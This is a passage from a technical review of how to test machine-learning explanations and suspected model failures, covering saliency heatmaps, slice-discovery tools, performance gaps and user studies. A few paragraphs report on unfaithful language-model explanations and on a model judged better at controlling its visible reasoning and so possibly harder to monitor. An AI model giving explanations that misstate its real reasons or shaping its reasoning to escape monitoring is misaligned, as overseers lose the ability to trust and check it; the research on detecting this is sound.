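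Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affects the model's error on a given image. For X-rays with the cue, the defective models' top-ranked training images more often had the cue too. These images also more often belonged to the right class, which is a good sign by a standard quality measure. The defective models could therefore look better than the normal ones.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

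Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess classifiers of dog breeds. Participants saw the predictions alone or with one kind of explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

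| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV led people to reject the defective model, and only when they knew about the cues. Among people who didn't, the model's median rating fell from 4 to 3 when they had explanations. They may have become less confident in it, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and influential training images lowered the rating of the normal model by the same amount.

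This result seems to conflict with demonstrations like the husky study, where heatmaps helped most students notice the snow. To explain such conflicts, Adebayo and colleagues argue that explanations often work when somebody already suspects the cue or knows which images to check, but that finding an unexpected cue is much harder.

### Would a sorted collection have helped?

The participants did not sort or filter a whole collection, and Adebayo and colleagues describe the usual practice as inspecting one heatmap at a time. A bulk view might have helped with the tag, because forty highlighted tags in a row would be harder to dismiss as a quirk than one, but their study did not test this inference.

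A bulk view can help only if the collection contains inputs affected by the failure. If none of the X-rays has a tag, no way of sorting them will reveal that the model relies on tags. The score used for sorting must also respond to the cue. Saliency Coverage falls if the heatmap highlights a tag outside the annotated hand, but it may hardly change if the model relies on a blur that the heatmap doesn't highlight.

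A pattern that repeats across many explanations can still be a false alarm, because a saliency method can make the same mistake on every image. If the method highlights tags that the model ignores, the sorted list will still start with forty highlighted tags. These will be more persuasive than a single example, but no better as evidence.

Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the heatmap for the class that the cue indicates. If an interface explains only the predicted class, reviewers could miss an X-ray where the tag raises the score for "before puberty" without changing the prediction.

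### The cost of false alarms

Suppose that a score flags suspicious instances. Let p be the share of instances that the fault affects, d the share of affected instances that the score flags, and f the share of unaffected instances that it flags by mistake. Then

share of flagged instances that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the fault affects 5 percent of 10,000 instances (p), and the score flags 80 percent of the affected instances (d) and 20 percent of the others (f). The score then flags 400 of the 500 affected instances and 1,900 of the 9,500 others. The fault affects only 400 of the 2,300 flagged instances, or about 17 percent.

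The score is still useful, since only 5 percent of a random sample would be real. But someone who opens ten flagged instances at random should expect fewer than two real ones, and has about a 15 percent chance of finding none. Reading all 2,300 at half a minute each would take 19 hours.

Reducing false alarms helps more here than improving detection. If the score caught every affected instance, the share of flagged instances that are affected would rise only to 21 percent. If it instead flagged only 5 percent of the unaffected instances, that share would rise to 46 percent. Narrowing the collection first also helps. In a subset where the fault affects 30 percent of instances, about 63 percent of those flagged by the original score would be affected. It therefore helps to filter by label and prediction before relying on an explanation score, as long as the filters don't remove the affected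 cases.

### Faults that heatmaps cannot show

A heatmap can be accurate and still draw attention away from the cause of an error. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples and the network's results on them. Half the participants also saw heatmaps of the examples.

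People with heatmaps predicted the network's behaviour correctly 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for people without them. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Across both groups, people correctly predicted fewer than half of the network's errors. They expected the network to succeed in 67.3 percent of cases, but it succeeded in only 42.9 percent. The study used one network, one saliency method and two classes, so the exact figures may not hold in other settings.

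The heatmaps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. Participants listed features they thought the network used. Among people with heatmaps, 83.9 percent of the features listed were things a heatmap can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6 percent among people without them. Those without heatmaps more often mentioned general properties such as brightness and contrast, which, like a sepia tint, can affect a prediction without belonging to any one part of the picture.

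Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest combining heatmaps with measures of such general properties. A table of instances could include columns for brightness, contrast and sharpness, and an analyst could sort by each one to check whether the errors cluster at one end. Sorting by sharpness might have exposed the blur that Adebayo and colleagues planted, which the heatmaps did not reveal.

Alqaraawi and colleagues found that when the network failed to recognise an object, the heatmap for that object usually highlighted very little. Some methods of reducing a heatmap to a set of pixels, such as keeping a fixed number of the strongest, still return a set when every pixel is weak, and that set's score means little. Storing each heatmap's total strength beside its score would let an analyst filter out the faint heatmaps and study them separately.

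### Do written explanations match the answer?

Written explanations can mislead a search in a different way, because a model can justify an answer using parts of the input that had little influence on that answer. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, measured this on more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from two small Llama models. After each answer, the model wrote five explanations. The researchers used saliency methods to score how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer and to each explanation.

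The two sets of scores were compared using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the words in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the larger model on a set of common-sense questions, the average correlation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a gradient method. In one example, a model had to complete a question about sailing and chose "windy". Its best explanation relied on "sails" and "windy", as the answer had, while its worst shifted the emphasis to the calm sea.

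A low correlation doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because writing a paragraph involves more of the prompt than choosing an option does, and the result depends on the saliency method. But readers are unlikely to notice a mismatch, because the explanations seem plausible. When three annotators rated a sample for plausibility on a three-point scale, the original models' explanations averaged 2.92.

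The correlation also does little to help find wrong answers. With LIME, its average for correct answers never differed from its average for incorrect ones by more than 0.011. Admoni and colleagues conclude that this kind of consistency is largely separate from accuracy, so someone sorting by it would find wrong answers throughout the list.

### Measuring faithfulness in newer models

One way to test faithfulness is to remove the words that an explanation cites and see whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that such tests are unreliable for language models. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and even removing a comma can change the result. A model may also still predict a film review's sentiment after all the words that express it are removed. This could mean that the explanation was unfaithful,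 or that the model relied on what it had learned in training once the input was no longer informative.

Another common test adds a misleading hint to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. If the model changes its answer to match but doesn't mention the hint, its explanation is unfaithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this test works only while models follow the hints. By 2025, Claude Opus 4 was reliably ignoring many of them, and Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model can therefore pass because it ignores the hints, even if its explanations are no more faithful than before.

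Mayne and colleagues propose a test based on prediction instead:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset, with at most two features changed.
3. Five other models predict how the first model will answer the new case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows which predictions were right.

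If A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without explanations and A₁ is the accuracy with them, the score is

normalized simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30, so they close 30 percent of the gap to perfect prediction.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The difference was only 2 to 4 percentage points, but it appeared for all five families. This is good evidence that the explanations contain some information about the models that wrote them.

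In the models tested for misleading explanations, about 6 to 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

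The first explanation looks reasonable on its own, and nothing in the picture or text would give it a low quality score. The contradiction appears only when someone compares it with the second case, so an interface for finding such failures would need to show pairs of similar inputs side by side. It could also let people sort explanations by how many predictors each one misled, though this would require several extra model runs per explanation.

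The gain is an average of results that ranged from 0.06 on moral dilemmas to 0.43 on diabetes cases, so a good result in one domain does little to predict the result in another. The tests also covered classification questions, where predictions are easy to check, and models that are no longer the newest. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes it as among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling the contents of its extended thinking. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

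The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem. The available tests rely on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models. Sorting written explanations can still reveal false or incomplete claims about the input, because checking those claims doesn't require knowing how the model reached its answer. But sorting can't establish that the stated reason caused the prediction.

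### When the score is wrong

Scoring software can make mistakes even when an explanation is faithful. Hossain and colleagues give an example from ExCritique in which a model says that a black shirt is white and supports this with claims that the picture doesn't confirm. The explanation scores 0 on both Concept Attribution and Visual Fidelity, and 0.001 on Contrastiveness. A bad explanation should score low, but the Contrastiveness score is hard to interpret because the possible answers are colours, and masking them removes the words that distinguish one answer from another.

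Masking would also remove the key word from a correct explanation that simply said the shirt was black. If this often produced low scores, filtering for low Contrastiveness would bring up many questions about colour, which would look like a systematic failure of the vision-language model when the fault was in the scoring. Five of the 16 people who tried ExCritique noticed cases where masking seemed to leave little evidence to score.

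The cow and sheep example, where the three scores disagreed, shows other limits. The explanation got full marks for Concept Attribution by naming the animals, but naming them doesn't show whether they compete. Visual Fidelity was low partly because claims about grazing and animal relationships depend on general knowledge and can't be confirmed from a single photograph, so a true claim could fail the check as easily as a false one.

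Filtering for low Visual Fidelity could therefore return questions that need common sense, even when their explanations are good. Users also found that some concepts were irrelevant to the question and that some of the questions used to check visual claims were uninformative. One user suggested giving more weight to the most important concepts.

Before treating a group of low scores as a failure of the model, an analyst can read the evidence behind twenty of them. If the explanation is at fault in only eight, the scoring needs attention first. Counting the types of question in the group also helps, because if many are about colour or common sense, that may mean there is a problem with the score.

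### Checks to run before a search

A team can estimate how well its tools work by planting a cue, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and then searching for it:

1. Add a tag to the photographs of one class in a copy of the training data, and train a copy of the model on it.
2. Add the tag to photographs from other classes and confirm that it changes the copy's answers.
3. Score and sort a collection in which some photographs have the tag. Count how many photographs with and without the tag the score flags.
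4. Repeat the third step with the original model, which never learned to use the tag. The tagged photographs should no longer stand out.

The third step provides the detection and false alarm rates for the formula above. The fourth shows whether the saliency method highlights tags that the model ignores. The check is more realistic if the person searching doesn't know which cue a colleague has planted. Repeating it with a blur or a change in brightness is also useful, since a method that finds a tag may miss both.

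If the team can't retrain the model, it can still test scores for written explanations. For example, it could start with fifty good explanations, add a false detail to some, remove a necessary fact from others, and check whether each change lowers the score it should. This tests the scoring software but not whether the explanations are faithful.

A less demanding way to check heatmaps is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers closest to the output, and compute the heatmaps again. If the heatmaps barely change, they reflect the picture more than anything the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues note that earlier research found this problem in methods that mainly pass positive values back through the network. One such method, Guided Backprop, detected known tags best in their tests but also raised the most false alarms. Layer-wise relevance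 propagation also uses special rules for the backward pass, so a team using SpRAy should check its own version.

The team should compare the sorted lists as well as the heatmaps. The corrected Saliency Coverage is better for this, because with the uncorrected score, object size alone could make the lists from the trained and randomised models look similar.

The team can sort the same instances using two saliency methods and compare the lists. If each method flags 100 of 10,000 instances and the two are unrelated, the lists will share one instance on average. An overlap of 40 would suggest that the methods are detecting something in common. If the lists share only two or three, the choice of method largely determines which instances the analyst sees.

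Two explanation methods may rarely agree. When Admoni and colleagues used LIME and a gradient method to rank the same five explanations, the methods chose the same best one only about a fifth of the time, no more often than chance. An analyst can start with the instances that both methods flag, but closely related methods may share the same fault, so LIME and a gradient method make a better pair than two gradient methods.

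## Testing a suspected failure

An explanation that passes these checks still gives an analyst only a suspicion. The suspicion usually comes from a deliberately filtered view, often one limited to errors, where an ordinary feature can look like the cause of the failure. To support a claim about the model, the analyst has to measure its performance on cases chosen without regard to whether it got them right.

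### The performance gap

A failure hypothesis describes in words a group of inputs on which somebody suspects the model does worse, such as "cows on grass". Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, judge such a hypothesis by its performance gap:

performance gap = accuracy on the whole class − accuracy on the group

The hypothesis counts as correct if the model's accuracy is lower on the group than on the class by more than a threshold, τ. With τ at 0.2, the gap has to be larger than 20 percentage points.

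A feature can appear in most of a model's errors simply because it appears in most of the data. In an invented example, a model has to recognise cows in 250 photographs. An analyst filters the collection to errors, opens 20 of them, and sees grass in 18. To test whether grass confuses the model, the analyst removes the filter and compares accuracy on the photographs with grass to accuracy on the whole class. Grass appears in 200 of the 250 photographs, and the model recognises the cow in 170 of those, or 85 percent. It recognises the cow in 215 of all 250, or 86 percent. The difference is only 1 point, so the hypothesis fails.

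The size of the group also limits the gap. If the group makes up a share s of the class, then

performance gap = (1 − s) × (accuracy on the rest of the class − accuracy on the group)

For the cows, this is (1 − 0.8) × (0.90 − 0.85), or 0.01. A group that makes up 80 percent of its class cannot have a gap of more than 20 points, even if the model gets every case in the group wrong and every other case right. It is better to compare a large group with the rest of its class, as *Domino* does, with a margin of 10 points in its experiments. The cows on grass are 5 points worse by that measure, but with only 50 photographs in the comparison group, chance could easily produce that difference.

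The threshold should also suit the model's overall accuracy. If a model is 99 percent accurate overall and 90 percent accurate on some group, its error rate on that group is ten times its overall rate, but the accuracy gap is only 9 points.

### Slices that contain only the failures

Software that searches for weak slices can create the same illusion without anyone setting a filter. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that correctly classifies about 90 percent of pictures of zebras with people. If an algorithm returns only the 10 percent it gets wrong, a person looking at the slice could conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people.

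Two such algorithms are Domino and PlaneSpot. Domino turns each picture into a vector using CLIP, a separate network that gives a picture and a matching caption similar vectors. It then fits a mixture model to the vectors, labels and predictions together, which describes the data as a set of overlapping clouds. Pictures tend to end up in the same cloud if they look alike and the model being tested treats them alike. The slices are the clouds where predictions and labels differ most. *Domino* reports that the algorithm found 36 percent of the known weak slices across 1,235 test settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

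Plumb and colleagues' PlaneSpot uses the tested model's own internal representation of each picture instead of CLIP's. It reduces that representation to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third, and clusters the pictures with a mixture model. It then ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A cluster of 100 pictures with 40 errors scores 16, so it ranks above a cluster of 10 pictures with 9 errors, which scores 8.1.

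### Do people draw the right conclusions?

Johnson and colleagues tested whether slices from these algorithms lead people to correct hypotheses. They trained an image network on MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and ran both algorithms on pictures of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For comparison, they made slices by drawing errors at random. Each of the three methods produced four slices per object, for a total of 60.

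The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, four from each method, without knowing which method had produced them. Before viewing the slices for an object, participants saw 40 random pictures of it and the model's accuracy on that class. For each slice, they looked at 20 pictures with the errors outlined in red, described one group of pictures on which they thought the model did worse, and marked the ones that fit. Together, the participants produced 180 hypotheses.

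To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank the pictures of the object by how well they matched the description. They checked up to 80 of the best matches by hand and kept up to 40 that fit. They found at least 15 fitting pictures for 136 of the hypotheses and excluded the other 44, which probably removed some hypotheses about rare groups. They measured accuracy on the whole class with the 100 pictures that CLIP rated most similar to a simple description such as "a photo of broccoli".

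With a threshold of 20 points, 73 percent of the hypotheses from Domino slices were correct, compared with 49 percent from PlaneSpot slices and 35 percent from random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant (p = 0.0007). That result may be less certain than it looks, because the test compared individual hypotheses even though each person wrote 12 of them and three people saw each slice.

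The percentages also depend heavily on how the researchers found and compared pictures. CLIP favours clear, typical views. The model recognised broccoli in 88 percent of the 100 comparison pictures but in only 58 percent of all the broccoli pictures. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the test in two other ways. In both, they compared the matching pictures with the whole class. In the second, they also changed the search to find pictures that fit the full description better than they fit the object's name alone.

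| Source of the slices | Main test | Compared with the whole class | Different search, whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% correct | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |

The order is the same in all three tests, so the evidence that Domino helped these participants is fairly good. The share of correct hypotheses is much less certain. For a person using Domino, it could be from about half to nearly nine in ten.

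### A convincing slice can still mislead

Participants found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors. On average, their descriptions fit about 13 of the 20 pictures. But descriptions that fit more of the pictures were no more likely to be correct (rank correlation 0.06, p = 0.60). Of the hypotheses that fit at least 15 pictures, 60 percent were correct, compared with 61 percent of all hypotheses about the two algorithms' slices.

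Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms search for errors. They can return the failures from a group that the model handles well, and those failures may look as similar to each other as the failures from a group it handles badly. A page of similar heatmaps in a view filtered to errors may likewise come from a group that the model handles well.

People also saw different things in the same slice. All three participants described the same group for only 25 percent of the 40 slices from the two algorithms, and each described a different group for 30 percent. In one case of agreement, all three described "broccoli on pizza". A team can use this disagreement by having several people describe a slice separately and then testing each description.

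### Writing the hypothesis as a filter

When Wu and colleagues tested Errudite, they found that two people can agree on a description and still mean different groups by it. Errudite replaces hand-assigned error labels with precise queries. For example, a user writes a query for questions longer than 20 words instead of labelling some questions as "long", and the tool applies the query to every instance.

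Ten people who had built reading comprehension models tried to reproduce error categories from a published analysis. One category was "imprecise answer boundaries", where the model finds roughly the right words but starts or stops in the wrong place. On average, the participants rated their confidence that they had captured the meaning at 4.8 out of 5, yet their groups ranged from 13.8 to 45.2 percent of the model's errors. One person counted answers that were up to two words off at either end, while another required a high overlap with the correct answer, regardless of where the words were.

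A simple query can count words in text, but it can't find "people feeding a giraffe" in photographs. For that hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues gave labellers a rule that required at least one visible person and food in the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. They based such rules on the pictures the participant had marked. The labellers didn't know whether the model had been right about the pictures.

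The description can also be too narrow or too broad. If a model does badly on all zebras, "zebras with people" will pass the test but misdescribe the fault. An analyst can check for this by removing one condition at a time. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) presents a tool for tabular data that lets people edit the conditions defining a group and compare the results. The 13 data scientists who tried it used this feature heavily to see what each condition contributed.

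### Including the right answers

Errudite's queries return right answers as well as errors, which can overturn a hypothesis that looks well supported. Wu and colleagues used the tool to study BiDAF, a model that answers questions by selecting words from a paragraph. When asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, BiDAF chose the composer of an earlier version. Four of the ten participants in their study had a hypothesis that would explain such errors: the model recognizes what type of answer it needs, such as a person or a date, but confuses the right answer with another of the same type.

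A search for errors of this kind returned 192, or 5.7 percent of all BiDAF's errors. This count alone is weak evidence for the suspected failure, because BiDAF was almost as accurate when the paragraph contained other candidates of the same type as the answer. When the answer was a name, a date or something similar, BiDAF was exactly right 80 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent when such candidates were present, a gap of 1 point, as with the cows on grass.

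Participants who had believed the hypothesis rejected or revised it after creating similar groups. Wu and colleagues also looked at ten published error analyses, each of which examined 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5 percent of the total. An analysis of errors alone can show how many fit a description, but not whether the model does worse on examples that fit it.

### Fresh cases and counterexamples

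The cases that suggested a hypothesis are poor evidence for it, because the hypothesis may have come from an accidental pattern in those cases. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with Deblinder, a tool that helps developers find patterns in short written reports from people who have seen a model make mistakes. The researchers paid online workers to write 163 reports about a model that detects whether someone is wearing glasses.

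Ten machine learning practitioners used the reports to form hypotheses, and seven of them suspected that glasses with thin, clear or missing rims caused the errors. Cabrera and colleagues give two reasons why the reports can't show whether this is true. First, they cover only errors, and the model may be right about most people with clear frames. Second, the workers guessed at the causes. If the people with clear frames also wore their glasses low on the nose, the position of the glasses could be the real cause.

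Deblinder therefore lets developers search the photo-sharing site Flickr for new pictures that fit a hypothesis and run the model on them. All ten practitioners found this useful. The researchers later retrained the model with 673 extra pictures, mostly from the groups on which the practitioners had most often suspected it of failing. It did better than a version retrained with 644 ordinary pictures of people with and without glasses at almost every size of the original training set, although the advantage shrank as that set grew. This suggests that at least some of the suspected weaknesses were real.

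Collecting new cases with a search engine can introduce a new bias, because the pictures that come first depend on how the search engine ranks them. In a small check by Johnson and colleagues, which used the same five hypotheses for two CLIP searches, the model got 47 percent of the matching pictures right from one search and 30 percent from the other. A hand-labeled random sample avoids this bias but takes more work. If the suspected group makes up a tenth of the class, finding 40 examples means looking at about 400 pictures.

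Johnson and colleagues note that most tools look for more cases like the ones that support a hypothesis, and they suggest looking for counterexamples. For the hypothesis about clear frames, these would include people with clear frames whom the model classifies correctly. If most of those people wear their glasses high on the nose, the position of the glasses becomes the better explanation.

Another test is whether errors become more common as the suspected condition becomes stronger. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to models that find objects in pictures. A vision-language model scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits a description, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". Among the objects that score above 0.5, the software fits a line relating score to error within each run of neighbouring scores. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a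 slope above 0.2, meaning that the error rate rises by more than 2 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the score.

On a benchmark of expert-defined faults, the method's precision among its top ten results was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. But the vision-language model's score may reflect its confidence rather than how strongly the condition applies. Picking the steepest of many lines also favours chance patterns, especially because a run can contain as few as five objects. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version that requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation.

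### Changing the suspected cue

A large gap shows that the model does worse on a group, but the cause may be something the group shares other than the suspected cue. Changing only that cue is a more direct test. In Deblinder, a developer can darken the glasses' frames in a photograph and see whether the model now detects the glasses.

Errudite makes such changes to a whole group at once. For the 192 errors where BiDAF had chosen a wrong answer of the right type, Wu and colleagues replaced that answer in the paragraph with a meaningless symbol. BiDAF then gave the correct answer in 48 percent of cases and a different wrong answer in 29 percent, usually another of the same type. In the remaining 23 percent, it chose the symbol that had replaced its original answer.

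These results are consistent with the 1-point gap. Competing answers contributed to many of the 192 errors, but paragraphs containing them were hardly more difficult for the model overall. A team repairing individual errors may care about the first result, but deciding whether the model has a general weakness requires the second.

An edit can also change the prediction for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. A few people who tried Errudite worried about this. For example, a meaningless symbol in the middle of a sentence is unusual, which could itself affect the prediction. It helps to make a similar edit to an irrelevant part of the input and check that the prediction stays the same.

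### Counting the filters

The more groups an analyst examines, the more likely one of them will look bad by chance. If the model's true accuracy on a group is 80 percent, the same as for the class, a random sample of 15 cases has about a 6 percent chance of showing accuracy of 60 percent or lower, an apparent gap of at least 20 points. Someone who checks 40 unrelated groups like this should expect two or three false alarms. With 40 cases per group, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent, and about one in nine searches of 40 groups would produce a false alarm.

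Interactive tools make this problem worse because each new filter takes only seconds. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), people reported insights from charts of artificial data, where the researchers knew which patterns were real. More than 60 percent of these insights were false. That figure depends partly on how many real patterns the data contained, so it doesn't transfer directly to a search for model failures.

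The two main remedies are to test the hypothesis on data that played no part in the search and to make the statistical test stricter as the number of comparisons grows. The simplest correction divides the significance level by that number, so after 40 comparisons a result would need a p-value below 0.05/40, or 0.00125. Zgraggen and colleagues found that accounting for every comparison a person made, including those that led to nothing, can work about as well as using a separate dataset. Software that searches for slices also makes comparisons. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which presents one such method, notes that people often choose the number of slices by rule of thumb.

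The display can also help. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) gave people a task that involved many comparisons and paid them according to their decisions. They found that showing uncertainty could improve the decisions and led to fewer false discoveries than making no correction. An interface for sorting explanations could likewise show a range around the accuracy of each filtered group, and that range would be wide for a group of 15.

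### A test from start to finish

The search through 10,000 photographs in an earlier section left a team suspecting that its classifier relied on snow to recognise wolves. If so, the classifier should do worse on wolves without snow. The team could test this as follows, again with invented numbers:

1. **Write the hypothesis as a filter.** The group is every photograph with the label "wolf" in which no snow is visible. The team sets a threshold of 10 points before looking at any results.
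2. **Remove the filters on errors, predictions and explanation scores.** The collection has 2,000 wolves, of which the classifier recognises 1,800, or 90 percent. It recognises 300 of the 400 without snow, or 75 percent. The gap is 15 points, so the hypothesis is worth testing further.
3. **Collect fresh cases.** The team gathers 400 new photographs of wolves without snow and, separately, 400 of wolves in general from the same sources. Accuracy is 72 percent on the first set and 89 percent on the second, for a gap of 17 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 22, entirely above the threshold. With 100 photographs in each set, it would have run from about 6 to 28.
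4. **Look for counterexamples.** The classifier recognised 288 of the new wolves without snow. If many of them stand on sand or pale rock, the team should change the hypothesis to "wolves without pale ground" and test it on another new set.
5. **Change the cue.** The team takes 50 snowy wolves that the classifier recognises and replaces the snow with grass. The answer changes for 30 of them. When the team replaces the snow with different snow instead, the answer changes for only 3, so the editing itself explains little of the effect.
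6. **Allow for the number of filters.** The team tried 25 filters during the search but tested only this hypothesis on the new photographs, so the interval in step 3 needs no correction. If it had tested five hypotheses on new photographs, it should have used 99 percent intervals.

A test that doesn't confirm the suspected failure is also informative. If the gap in step 3 had been 2 points, the classifier might still have relied on snow, as the heatmaps suggested, but the team would have had no evidence that relying on snow made it less accurate on wolves without snow.

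### What to record

Someone who wasn't part of the search should be able to repeat the test. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, sets out what developers should document so that auditors can assess a system. This includes how they searched for weaknesses, what they found and what they did about it. In one of the guideline's examples, a classifier recognised ships by the pattern of the waves, so the developers retrained it on pictures with more varied waves.

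Under the guideline, developers who used a visual interface should describe its data formats, displays and linked views, how it processes the data, and which weaknesses they found with it. If people will keep using the interface to look for weaknesses after deployment, the developers should also specify what counts as a weakness. In another example, a system fails to detect a pedestrian in a red sweater. Experts mark that part of the picture, search the dataset for similar pictures, and measure how well the system does on them.

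Poretschkin and colleagues ask developers to test the model on data that wasn't used in training and to report the performance measures, target values and results. The developers have to justify the targets in light of the intended use. If the system misses a target, they should record the case, the correction and the lessons learned. Poretschkin and colleagues also ask for a check of the explanation method, similar to the one with random weights in the previous section.

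For a hypothesis that came from sorting or filtering, the record also needs the exact filter, any rules for labelling pictures, the source of the new cases, and the number of cases behind each percentage. It should list the other filters the team tried, including those that revealed no suspected failure, because a reader can't judge a surprising gap without knowing how many groups the team examined to find it.

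## Whether these interfaces help people find more errors

Teams can test a failure they suspect from a plain spreadsheet or a random sample of errors just as well as one they suspect from an interface for sorting and filtering explanations. The interface is therefore worth the extra effort only if it helps people find more real failures or find them faster. To show this, a study has to compare the interface with a simpler method and check whether the failures people found are real.

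Few studies let people search a collection of examples and also check what they find against the model's actual faults. Johnson and colleagues did both, but their participants saw photographs that algorithms had grouped, without model explanations. Adebayo and colleagues knew exactly which faults their models had, but didn't let people search a collection.

### ExCritique against a spreadsheet

Hossain and colleagues ran the closest test, which they published with ExCritique in November 2026. Sixteen people, twelve of them doctoral students, acted as developers checking a vision-language model's explanations before deployment. They spent ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-style interface, trying to find as many faulty explanations or questionable scores as they could. Each person saw a different dataset in each interface. The researchers varied the order and the pairing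 so that neither practice nor an easier dataset would favour one interface.

| Average per person | ExCritique | Spreadsheet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential issues flagged | 2.44 | 1.69 | 0.75 (95% interval 0.04 to 1.47, p = .04) |
| Examples opened | 6.25 | 5.56 | 0.69 (95% interval −0.71 to 2.09, p = .31) |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 69.7 | 72.5 | No clear difference |
| Workload score, out of 100 | 27.0 | 27.8 | No clear difference |

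Across all sixteen people, these averages add up to 39 flags from 100 opened examples with ExCritique and 27 from 89 with the spreadsheet. Hossain and colleagues explain that people using ExCritique found interesting examples quickly and spent longer on them, while people using the spreadsheet jumped around more.

Nobody independently checked whether the flagged issues were real, so the advantage of only 12 flags could easily disappear. For example, if 23 of the 39 flags and 23 of the 27 were correct, people would have found the same number of real problems with each interface. Filtering for low scores also shows people examples that the software has already marked as suspect, which may make them more willing to object. Sorting has the same effect, but less strongly if people sort less often than they filter.

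The count also combines faults in the model's explanations with apparent problems in their scores, though both are useful to find. A participant who caught the model inventing a detail was credited with one issue, and so was a participant who thought a Contrastiveness score made no sense. The study counted examples, so three explanations with the same fault counted as three issues, and it didn't measure whether anyone recognised a systematic failure.

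Participants also rated both interfaces from 1 to 7 on five statements. They gave ExCritique higher ratings for understanding explanation quality (median 6.5 against 5.5, p = .015) and for understanding how well the automated scores worked (6.0 against 5.5, p = .011). Ratings for efficiency, transparency and trust did not clearly differ. A Bonferroni correction for the five comparisons would lower the significance level from 0.05 to 0.01, and neither difference would then be significant.

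Hossain and colleagues expect ExCritique's advantage to grow as people get used to it. One participant said that finding problematic examples took time to work out but was then "pretty easy". Their expectation is plausible because ten minutes is little time to learn three new scores and a new interface. But the study didn't follow anyone for longer, and some participants preferred the spreadsheet for examining one example closely.

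### What the comparison isolates

The spreadsheet was a good baseline because it had the same images, explanations, scores and supporting evidence as ExCritique. It also had charts of the score distributions, and people could sort it, but it lacked interactive filtering and linked views. If the difference in flags is real, it therefore comes from how people could navigate the information.

The study can't separate the effects of brushing, the presets, the map and the other linked views, because ExCritique had all of them. It also can't show whether the explanations or their scores helped, because every participant had both. A person who could filter only by label and prediction might have found just as many problems with the model.

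### Two guided case studies

The evidence for Shared Interest comes from two conversations. Boggust and colleagues spent 30 minutes looking at skin lesions with the dermatologist and 45 minutes looking at beer reviews with the machine learning researcher. They structured each session around the eight cases, asked open questions, and let the expert decide what to pursue.

The dermatologist at first trusted the model, after seeing malignant lesions that it had classified correctly using the lesion itself. After seeing cases where it relied on surrounding skin or artifacts, the dermatologist no longer trusted the model and said they would discard it. Boggust and colleagues argue that someone looking at random images might have missed this pattern and would not have known how common it was.

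That argument is reasonable, but nobody in the study looked at random images. The researchers chose which cases to show, so the dermatologist didn't have to discover that it was worth filtering for correct predictions with salient pixels outside the lesion. The model was also a demonstration, which is easier to reject than a model a hospital has paid for. The researchers had trained it themselves, for only four passes through the data, and its balanced accuracy was 82 percent.

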